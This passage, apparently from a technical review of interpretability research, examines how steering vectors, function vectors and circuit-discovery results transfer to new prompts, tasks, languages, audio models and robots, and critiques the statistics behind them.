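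Multiple-choice questions also supply the answers, so to hallucinate, a model only has to choose a false statement that someone else wrote. In free text, it has to generate the false statement itself. Finally, a two-answer score measures a single prediction, whereas free text requires a prediction for every token. Experimenters typically add the vector at each of these steps, and each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a small disturbance can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

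Raj tested the frozen vectors on free text with 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, in all four models. Another language model, which did not know which replies were steered, scored them from 0 to 4 for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

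Sycophancy in written answers matched the multiple-choice results in both directions. Steering reduced refusal as intended but did not increase it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, so the vector that had worked on multiple-choice questions, including those from TruthfulQA, did not control whether hallucination rose or fell in written answers. One possible reason is that any strong steering makes the model's claims a little less reliable. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, and 24 prompts per behaviour is a small sample.

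In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 replies steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination did not finish within 4,096 tokens, a failure that a two-answer score could not have revealed. Raj removed these prompts and their unsteered counterparts from the comparison. This keeps the comparison fair, but the scores describe only the prompts on which the steered model could finish.

### Steering that depends on the input

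If a fixed vector moves some inputs the wrong way, an obvious remedy is to choose a different push for each input. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, do this by comparing the current activation $h$ with stored examples. Call the $n_b$ activations that show the desired behaviour $b_j$, and the $n_a$ activations that do not $a_i$. Each desired example attracts $h$ and each undesired one repels it, with nearby examples counting most:

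$$g = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_j k(h,b_j)(b_j-h) - \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_i k(h,a_i)(a_i-h), \qquad k(h,y)=e^{-\lVert h-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The method then moves $h$ by a fixed distance in the direction of $g$. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. With an ordinary dot product in place of $k$, the direction no longer depends on $h$, and the method becomes steering with the usual difference of averages.

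As a one-dimensional example of what the method can add, suppose the undesired examples lie at 0, while half the desired ones lie at −2 and half at +2. The undesired and desired examples both average 0, so the usual steering vector is zero. Any other fixed vector would move some activations towards the nearer desired group and others away from it, much as the same push had opposite effects in the ReLU example. With $\sigma = 1$, the method gives $g = +0.63$ for an activation at 0.5 and $g = -0.63$ for one at −0.5, so each moves towards the nearer desired group.

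This could help with behaviours whose questions fall into two clusters, if the clusters correspond to separate regions of activations. It would not help if the clusters come from the answer letters and the activations at the steered layer don't reflect which letter is desired.

Abdullaev and colleagues describe several methods related to theirs. One trains a classifier on the activations and follows its gradient. Others use sparse autoencoders, or optimal transport, a way to move one distribution of activations onto another efficiently. Abdullaev and colleagues argue that fixed steering vectors can fail on activations outside the original distribution, and that raising the strength to compensate can damage the model's other abilities.

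An adaptive rule has its own problem with unfamiliar inputs. If the activation in the example is moved to 6, far from all the stored ones, the combined pull is only about −0.0007, but the method still takes a full-length step because it uses only the direction of $g$. That direction depends almost entirely on the nearest stored example. The step moves towards this example if it shows the desired behaviour, and otherwise pushes the activation even further from all the stored examples. The suggested default for $\sigma$, the median distance between stored examples, makes this less likely for mild shifts because most examples still have some influence.

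Abdullaev and colleagues report that their method has stronger effects than competing methods on four standard behaviours. One could test the argument about unfamiliar activations by building the stored examples under a plain prompt and applying the method under a conflicting instruction, as Tan and colleagues did with fixed vectors. The test should compare the method with a fixed vector of the same step length and with a version of the method rebuilt from examples in the new setting.

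## Steering in new tasks, output formats and languages

The tests so far changed a prompt's instruction, subject or dataset but kept the task much the same. Function vectors allow a harder test, because experimenters build them from prompts of one form and insert them into prompts of another.

### Building a function vector and inserting it elsewhere

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it will usually continue with "late". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the information about which task the examples show. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) sets out their procedure for a task $t$:

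1. Average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task. Call this average $\bar{a}^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples to hide the task.
3. On the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how far this brings back the right answer.
4. Keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effect, and add up their averages:

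$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t.$$

The same small set of heads had a strong effect on many tasks.

To use the vector elsewhere, an experimenter adds $\alpha v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that has no examples. The prompt "early:" doesn't indicate that the task is to give an antonym, so if the model now answers "late", the vector must have supplied the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that this method works for various tasks and prompt variations. Averaging over many prompts may not be necessary, since *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from each prompt and tests it at different layers and strengths.

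The same vector has to produce a different answer for each word, so later layers must combine it with the word in the prompt, much as they combined the state edit with the next move. But the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested did not recreate the activations that worked examples produce.

### Twelve tasks in eight templates

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested transfer between differently worded prompts for 12 tasks. It used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates in four styles. The antonym templates included "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =", "What is the antonym of {X}?" and "Antonym relation: {X} maps to". This gives 56 ordered pairs of templates per task for each model, and 4,032 across all tasks and models.

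Nadaf built the vectors more simply than Todd and colleagues did. Each vector is the average residual stream at the last token of 15 prompts with five worked examples each, minus the average for the same inputs without examples. The table shows the nine tasks that worked in base Llama. Each transfer ratio is calculated from two of Nadaf's accuracies, with the unsteered accuracy subtracted from both.

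| Task | Unsteered | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 1.02 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 0.74 |
| Capital of a country | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.94 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 0.35 |
| Colour of an object | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 1.02 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 0.75 |
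| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 1.11 |
| Capital letters | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.81 |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 0.91 |

Most of the ratios are close to 1. The exception is translation into Spanish, where the carried vectors raised accuracy from 0.56 without steering to 0.656, only about a third of the possible improvement to 0.833. Nadaf attributes this to a few templates that yielded weak vectors. All of these figures are the best over the layers and strengths that Nadaf tried, so they measure how well the direction carries over, but not whether a strength chosen for one template suits another.

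Whether the two templates shared a style made no significant difference to average accuracy in any of the six models. In base Llama, for example, accuracy was 0.424 when they shared a style and 0.438 when they did not.

However, every template names its task, so the vector is not the only source of that information. Without steering, base Llama gave the right capital only 8% of the time, even when the prompt specified that task. A model of this size has presumably learned far more capitals than that. The vector may therefore have done more to make the model answer immediately in a word or two than to specify the task. Inserting another task's vector, as Shih and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

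Nadaf also converted the vectors directly into token scores. The top tokens were mostly unrelated to any right answer, even for vectors that achieved over 90% accuracy. This supports the view that later layers do much of the computation that produces the answer.

### Tasks that fail in their own template

No task failed in its own templates in all six models. Spelling a word backwards came closest, staying below Nadaf's threshold of 10% accuracy in four models, followed by reversing the sentiment of a text, which stayed below it in three. Even after five worked examples, the models reversed sentiment with at most 5% accuracy, so there was little ability for a vector to bring out. By contrast, the fine-tuned Llama spelled words backwards with 47% accuracy after five examples but only 18.5% with steering, so the vector brought out only part of the model's ability.

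Tasks where steering fails can distort an average. If accuracy is 3% with a template's own vector and 3% with one taken from another template, the gap is zero, which looks like perfect transfer. These tasks can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any single task. An earlier study by Nadaf covered three tasks in one model, and steering barely worked on two of them. The study found a correlation of −0.572 between transfer accuracy and the cosine similarity of two templates' vectors, which suggested that similar vectors transfer worse.

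For a hypothetical example, suppose the pairs of vectors for a task where steering works have cosines around 0.5 and accuracies around 0.8, while those for a task where it fails have cosines around 0.9 and accuracies near zero. When we pool the two tasks, higher cosines go with lower accuracy, even though cosine is unrelated to accuracy within either task. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

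With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across models. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. In the fine-tuned Mistral, the pooled correlation (−0.19) and the average within-task correlation (+0.14) still had opposite signs.

Pooling may also affect Nadaf's conclusion that failed transfer is mainly due to poor source templates. Templates in which steering worked well also tended to yield vectors that worked elsewhere, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. But there is only one such correlation per model, and easy tasks score highly in most templates. Some of the correlation probably reflects differences between tasks, so a separate correlation for each task would be a better test.

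To locate the effect, Nadaf used activation patching between a run steered with the vector from the prompt's own template and a run steered with a vector from a different template. Nadaf copied the residual stream between the runs one layer at a time and measured how much accuracy this restored. For past tenses, plurals, antonyms and first letters, copying a single layer could restore full accuracy in four or five of the six models. The best layers were 12 to 18 in base Llama and 24 to 32 in the fine-tuned version. For spelling backwards and reversing sentiment, no layer restored any accuracy in five models. These zeros are weak evidence, because a vector that barely works has almost no effect to restore. The positive results show that the difference between the two runs passes through the residual stream at those layers, but they don't identify which heads or MLPs use it.

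### Writing styles in summaries and emails

Nadaf's tasks needed only a word or two of output, but a style must last for a whole text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing preferences such as rhetorical questions, archaic language and rhyme. They had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer short general questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", with instructions to use or avoid a style. They built the usual mean-difference vectors from the two sets of answers, then chose the layer and strength that gave the strongest style while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100, using another language model as the judge.

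Some styles were hard to steer even on these general questions. The ten most steerable styles in both models included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, and capitals for emphasis. The ten least steerable in both included rhyme, screenplays, tweets and third-person narration. Subbiah and colleagues point out that the difficult styles don't affect all parts of a text equally. Rhyme, for example, matters mostly at the ends of lines, but steering adds the same fixed vector at every token.

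They then applied the tuned vectors to two longer tasks, summarising a document and writing an email based on one. Many styles came out much weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. However, the two tasks tested different styles. The summary styles included rhyme and headers, while the email styles included sarcasm and emojis, so the results don't show that summaries are harder to steer. They didn't transfer any vectors between the two tasks.

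The judge also changed, from a model that scored styles from 0 to 100 to a different one that scored them from −2 to 2. The comparison uses final scores without subtracting the unsteered model's score in each task. The measured drop therefore combines the loss of steering effect with differences in the judges and in how the model writes without steering.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering transfers better when the style is natural in the new task. The tweet style fits this explanation, because it was weak on general questions but much stronger in summaries, which are short like tweets. Second-person narration fits less well, because it transferred badly in both models even though emails normally address the reader as "you".

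### Several vectors at once

A user who wants emails that are both formal and sarcastic needs two steering vectors, one for each style. Adding the second vector changes the activations to which the first is added, so the first is then used in a new setting. If the read-out from these activations were linear, the effects of the two vectors would add up.

Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways to combine two vectors, and tested them on the general questions so that the task and the judge stayed the same:

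- "Different layers" applies each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- "Orthogonalised" removes from the second vector the part that points along the first, then adds the two.
- "Tuned mean" averages the two vectors at their tuned strengths.
- "Unit norm" scales each vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a shared strength.

The table shows the average change in the style score compared with using each vector alone, and the coherence of the resulting text. Both use 100-point scales.

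| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles, and only the unit-norm methods kept the text coherent by the researchers' standard. One style often dominated the other.

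With up to four styles in summaries and emails, the unit-norm text became more coherent as the styles faded. Geometry can explain this. If $n$ vectors of length 1 are at right angles to one another, their average $u$ satisfies

$$u \cdot \hat{v}_j = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \lVert u \rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

At a fixed strength, going from two styles to four halves the push along each style and shortens the total push by about 30%. To give each of four styles the push it would get alone, the combined vector must be twice as long as a single style's vector, but a longer vector is more likely to make the text incoherent. With four styles, most of the methods scored around zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2.

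### Other languages

A new language changes nearly every token but can leave the task and style the same. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) built vectors for figures of speech in one language and applied them while models wrote in another. Across 408 comparisons, steering raised the outcome measure, a rate called TBR, from 12.1% to 20.4%. When results were averaged by model and language, TBR rose in 23 of 24 cases. The gains were not symmetric, so a language whose vectors work well in other languages may not gain as much from theirs.

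Sentiment steering can also work across languages. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a direction built from multilingual word lists shifted Gemma-3's mostly neutral text in 11 languages towards positive or negative sentiment.

Researchers have also built vectors for specific languages. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) learned vectors that move a model's activations for a non-English prompt towards those for the same prompt in English, to make better use of the model's stronger abilities in English. On maths problems in ten languages, one version of the method raised the average accuracy of the model Aya23-8B from 32.6% to 38.6%.

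Mahmoud and colleagues found that one language's vector worked better on another language the more similar the two languages' representations were. The evidence is thin, because they tested only six transfers, all between languages chosen for their similarity. They tested Spanish and German in both directions, Chinese and Japanese in both directions, French to Spanish, and Russian to Spanish.

There is a simple reason to expect this pattern. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation for prompts in language $k$. If the vector for language $m$ is the difference $\mu_{\text{en}} - \mu_m$, adding it to language $k$ gives

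$$\mu_k + (\mu_{\text{en}} - \mu_m) = \mu_{\text{en}} + (\mu_k - \mu_m).$$

The remaining distance from English is then the distance between $k$ and $m$. The carried vector brings $k$ closer to English only if $k$ is closer to $m$ than to English. For example, put English at (0, 0), Spanish at (3, 1), German at (3, −1) and Japanese at (−2, 4). The Spanish vector is (−3, −1). It reduces German's distance from English from 3.2 to 2, but increases Japanese's from 4.5 to 5.8. (One of the two methods that Mahmoud and colleagues used finds a vector of approximately this kind. The other trains the vector on the model's responses.)

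This reasoning doesn't apply in the same way to sentiment or figures of speech. A sentiment vector built in Spanish is the difference between two averages over Spanish text, so whatever all Spanish text has in common cancels out. The distance between two languages then matters only if the model represents sentiment differently in each. Style vectors should therefore work in distant languages more often than language vectors do. Researchers could test this by applying both kinds of vector across the same pairs of languages.

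*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that language vectors carried over to related languages and to other datasets, in experiments with three models and 19 languages. Some transfers to new tasks failed, and the paper leaves the reason to future work.

Model size may also matter. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that pushing activations towards English improved the performance of the smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, while pushing them in the opposite direction made it worse. The larger models relied more on representations specific to each language. If this means that languages lie further apart in larger models, language vectors should carry over less well in those models.

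### Audio models and robots

*Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) shows unusually clear transfer with a direction that makes the audio model Qwen2-Audio transcribe speech without a written instruction. A direction built from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, worked almost as well on CommonVoice, which volunteers recorded, and vice versa. With no steering, or with a random vector of the same length, the error rate was above 150%. (It can exceed 100% because the model adds words that nobody spoke.) Unlike Nadaf's templates, the prompt here didn't name the task, so the direction must have supplied it.

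In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied models that guide a robot from camera images and written directions. One of these, DualVLN, outputs arrows and movements rather than words for directions. They found neurons associated with the words "left" and "right", and fixed their values to promote "left" and suppress "right". Left turns rose by 7.8% and right turns fell by 3.0%. The neurons therefore seem to affect movement even though the model doesn't output those words, but the test covered only five episodes.

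Makowski and colleagues ran their main transfer test on AwareVLN, a model that at each step either writes out reasoning or goes straight to an action. In simulation, it reasoned at 12% of steps with its usual camera, but at only 3% with the robot's lower, wide-angle camera. They built a vector from data recorded with the usual camera, subtracting the average activation before direct actions from the average before reasoning. With the vector added in the wide-angle simulation, the model reasoned at 20% of steps at a strength of 0.5, 90% at 2 and 100% at 4. Random vectors never raised the rate above 3%. This is strong evidence that the vector's effect on reasoning carried over to the new camera.

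The researchers also tested whether more reasoning helps a robot reach its destination, in over 40 real-world trials covering 8 scenes and 12 instructions. The unsteered model always went first. If an operator judged that it had failed, by committing to a wrong choice or getting stuck in a loop, they applied the vector at a strength of 3. The robot succeeded in 37.2% of trials without steering. It recovered from 59.3% of the failures after steering was applied, and the success rate including these recoveries was 74.4%. These percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries from 27 failures.

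In this design, steering could only raise the success rate, because the experimenters never used it on a run that was going well. They also report no second attempts without steering. If failed runs succeeded on an unsteered second attempt as often as runs did on the first, about 10 of the 27 would have recovered anyway, and only 6 recoveries would be due to the vector. The number of unaided recoveries could be lower, since the failures probably include the harder routes and a robot in a loop may stay there. It could also be higher if the operator sometimes stepped in just before the robot would have corrected itself. Deciding at random after each failure whether to steer would measure the effect of steering, but it would take more trials. With only 27 failures, the 95% interval for the recovery rate already runs from about 41% to 75%.

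### Surface form, task and unsteered behaviour

Transfer does not seem to require similar surface form, since Nadaf's vectors worked as well across styles as within them. It doesn't require similar unsteered behaviour either, since the vector could still raise AwareVLN's rate of reasoning to 100% after the new camera cut it to a quarter of its usual level. This is consistent with the weak correlations Tan and colleagues found between unsteered behaviour and transfer.

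In Nadaf's results for base Llama, the gain in accuracy from steering has a correlation of only about 0.36 with unsteered accuracy across the 12 tasks. For vectors carried between templates, the correlation is −0.26 in the nine tasks that worked. Nadaf's correlations between steered and unsteered accuracy are higher, at 0.72 to 0.87, but the gain is a fairer measure of how much unsteered behaviour matters. Steered accuracy includes whatever the model could do without steering, so it would correlate with unsteered accuracy even if steering added the same amount to every task.

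The improvement from five worked examples predicts the gain from steering better, with a correlation in the same model of 0.86 within a template and 0.61 between templates. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because both gains are measured from the same unsteered accuracy, and they come from a few tasks in one model. But they suggest that the gain from steering depends mostly on whether the model has an ability that a suitable prompt can bring out. Having the ability was not always enough, since base Llama put 86% of words into capital letters after five examples but only 41% with steering. Worked examples are still a quick check before using a function vector on a new task or format, because if they don't help, the vector probably won't either.

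## Ablations and circuits tested on new inputs and tasks

The experiments so far mostly used steering, but we can also ask whether ablation results hold in new settings. The most detailed of these results are circuits, subsets of a model's components and connections that are said to carry out a task. Researchers usually find and test a circuit on prompts from one template. A harder test is whether the same circuit still does the task when the wording changes.

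### Finding and scoring a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, largely by hand. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to "John" at the last word, and a final group copies the remaining name.

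Algorithms now do most of this work. The procedure that Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, follow is typical:

1. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one of the same length. For IOI, a random third name replaces the second "John", so no name is repeated and the sentence no longer favours "Mary".
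3. Score each edge by how much the output depends on it.
4. Average the scores over all prompts and keep the top edges, for example the top 5%.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, write the score of edge $e$ as

$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\Big(L\big(M(q \mid do(e \leftarrow e'))\big) - L\big(M(q)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is the metric, usually the logit difference, and $e'$ is the value the edge carries on the corrupted prompt. Computing this directly takes a separate run for every edge, so most researchers estimate all the scores at once from gradients. The method that Rai and colleagues use by default, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the original prompt. Both versions score edges one at a time. As Wu and Barez point out, the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects, so the highest-scoring edges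 need not form the best circuit.

The next step is to check whether the chosen edges are enough. The experimenter keeps the circuit $C$ intact, replaces everything outside it, and measures the average logit difference $m(C)$. Faithfulness compares this with the full model $G$ and with an empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which every edge has been replaced:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

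Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the empty circuit's is −0.5. A circuit that reaches 2.7 has a faithfulness of $3.2/4 = 0.8$.

The score has no upper or lower limit, and it becomes erratic when the denominator is small. For one multiple-choice question, Wu and Barez measured −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 on the corrupted question and 0.10 for a circuit, which gives a faithfulness of about 2.2. Their alternative treats overshooting and undershooting alike. In the notation above it is

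$$1 - \min\big(|1 - f|,\, 1\big),$$

so this circuit scores 0.

### The choice of replacement

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues insert values from the corrupted prompt, a form of patching that circuit papers usually call ablation. Others use zeros or averages. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that changing the replacement changes the scores and can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

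The corrupted IOI prompt differs from the original by a single name, so components outside the circuit whose activations are taken from it still supply everything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a person's name should come next. Replacing those activations with zeros removes this shared information too and gives the circuit inputs that never occur in normal use. The same circuit could score 0.9 with corrupted-prompt activations and 0.3 with zeros on the same prompts. If one group reported the 0.9 on the original template and another reported the 0.3 on a new template, the circuit would seem not to carry over, even though the drop came from the change in replacement method.

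The choice of replacement affects both which circuit an algorithm finds and how that circuit scores. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. With the same threshold on IOI, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when the replacements came from corrupted prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros.

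Applying the same rule to a new dataset can change the intervention. In Rai and colleagues' three-name version of IOI, for example, corruption replaces two names instead of one. Comparing two circuits on the same target prompts, with the same replacements, is therefore safer than comparing one circuit's scores on two sets of prompts.

### Self-repair

Ablation effects also vary because other parts of the network can compensate for the ablated part. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 that do little in normal use but start copying the right name when an experimenter ablates the heads that usually copy it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar "hydra effect", in which another component partly compensates for the loss of an important attention head or layer.

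Let $d(x)$ be what a head contributes directly to the logit difference on input $x$, and $\rho(x)$ the fraction of the loss that later layers make up. The effect of ablating the head is then

$$-\big(1 - \rho(x)\big)\, d(x).$$

Suppose a head contributes 2 on every prompt, but when it is ablated, later layers make up for 90% of the missing contribution on half the prompts and 10% on the rest. Ablating the head then has an effect of −0.2 on the first kind of prompt and −1.8 on the second, for an average of −1.0. In a target dataset where 90% of the prompts are of the first kind, the average is −0.36. The head contributes the same amount in both datasets, but ablation makes it seem only about a third as important in the target.

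Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair across several model families and sizes, and found that it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected ($\rho > 1$), so ablating a helpful head improved the output.

Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before the final read-out, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the stream has size 10 and a total of 4 in the direction of the right answer, of which one head supplies 1. The read-out is $4/10 = 0.4$. Removing the head would lower it to $3/10 = 0.3$ if the stream stayed the same size. But if the stream shrinks to 9.2, the read-out is $3/9.2 = 0.326$, which recovers about a quarter of the drop. How much the stream shrinks depends on the head's output and on everything else in the stream, both of which change with the prompt.

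Self-repair is thus an effect modifier, but it is hard to use in the reweighting formula because no known feature of a prompt predicts how much repair will occur. An experimenter can prevent self-repair by holding all later components at their original values during the ablation. This isolates the direct contribution $d(x)$, which may be more stable across datasets but doesn't predict what the model will do when someone removes the head and lets the rest of the network respond.

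### Circuits moved between versions of one task

Rai and colleagues made the most systematic test of circuits on new prompts. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of tokens) and entity binding (reading which object is in which box, then saying what one box contains). Each version changed one thing, such as the number of names, the word order or the kind of label. For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping 5% of the edges, and scored it on 200 held-out prompts from the other versions.

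The comparison is with the target's own circuit. If $C_i$ comes from version $i$ and $C_j$ from version $j$, the shortfall on $j$'s test prompts $D_j$ is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

A transfer counts as a failure if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They tested 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

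| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. Sequence completion transferred without exception.

Some of the losses were large. With eight objects in eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the circuit for the eighth object scored 0.93. Other losses were barely above the noise floor. In one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the loss in one direction was 5.9 percentage points, and the noise floor was 5.3.

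The most consistent failure came from replacing names with letters ("Person X and Person Y went to the store"). In all three models, the IOI circuit for each kind of prompt failed on the other. In GPT-2, the circuit for names fell 27 points short on letters, and the circuit for letters fell 13 points short on names.

If transfer fails in both directions, Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that the model handles the two versions by different mechanisms. If it works in only one direction, they suggest that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Their scores for GPT-2 also suggest a simpler explanation. In the table below, each row is a circuit and each column is a set of test prompts. "Giver first" means prompts that begin "When John and Mary", and "filler" adds a clause in which Mary talks on the phone.

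| Circuit found on | Two names | Giver first | Filler | Letters | Passive | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Giver first | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Filler | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Passive | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Three names | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

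On passive sentences, the giver-first circuit scores 0.85 and the passive circuit only 0.52, a transfer ratio of 1.6 by analogy with steering. In the full table, which has a seventh version, a circuit found on another version beats the target version's own circuit in 12 of 42 cases. Searching on a version's own prompts therefore does not reliably find the best circuit for that version, even with 600 prompts. If the algorithm happens to find a good circuit for one version and a poor one for another, the good circuit will transfer and the poor one won't, whether or not GPT-2 uses a single mechanism for both.

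The noise floor does not cover this possibility, because it measures only how much a fixed circuit's score varies with the test prompts, not how much the circuit would change if the algorithm started from 600 different prompts of the same kind. That change is considerable. Rai and colleagues found that circuits from two separate halves of the same version shared only 58% of the edges that appear in either circuit. The seven pairs that failed both ways shared between 30% and 48%, still far above the 3% expected of two random sets.

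Wu and Barez saw the same instability with single prompts. They looked for circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2. Circuits found from one IOI prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, whereas a circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. In one case, the circuit found from a prompt failed on that prompt, while small circuits found from its paraphrases succeeded. A paraphrase can hardly reveal the model's mechanism better than the prompt itself, so noisy edge scores probably caused the failure.

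The shortfall also counts overshooting the full model's effect as success. In Qwen, the circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11. The eight-box circuit therefore transfers by the definition of $\Delta$, even though it produces almost twice the full model's effect. Wu and Barez's formula, applied to these averages, gives the eight-box circuit 0.02 and the two-box circuit 0.89.

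### One circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit can score well on a dataset even if the model uses more than one mechanism to handle it. Rai and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 with a dataset that was half IOI and half sequence completion. The IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the empty circuit. But a circuit found from the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks, matching each task's own circuit with the same number of edges. Of its edges, 27% were in both separate circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 2% in neither.

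The pattern held for all ten task pairs tested with EAP-IG, but not always with a cruder estimate of the edge scores. With the cruder estimate, a Llama circuit found using a mix of addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

A blended circuit works for predicting a new setting that contains the same kinds of prompt in different proportions. If the setting includes a third kind, the circuit doesn't help predict it, because nobody knows which of the two mechanisms, if either, the model will use on those prompts.

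Rai and colleagues' remedy is to cluster the prompts by which edges score highly on each before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither version's circuit transferred to the other, the clusters separated the two versions almost perfectly for IOI and well for entity binding. For the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can therefore suggest where to split a dataset, mainly when the difference between versions is already large.

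### Components that different tasks share

Earlier results were more encouraging. Merullo and colleagues (2023) compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. In a larger version of GPT-2, about 78% of the attention heads in the circuits for the two tasks were the same. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they do in IOI. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because the researchers used what they knew about IOI to predict an intervention that would work on the colour task.

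Nainani and colleagues (2024) changed the IOI prompts so that the recipient's name also appears twice. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues described selects the name that appears only once, so it should fail on these prompts. GPT-2 could still do much of the task, and the circuit for the new prompts reused all the original heads and added some connections between them.

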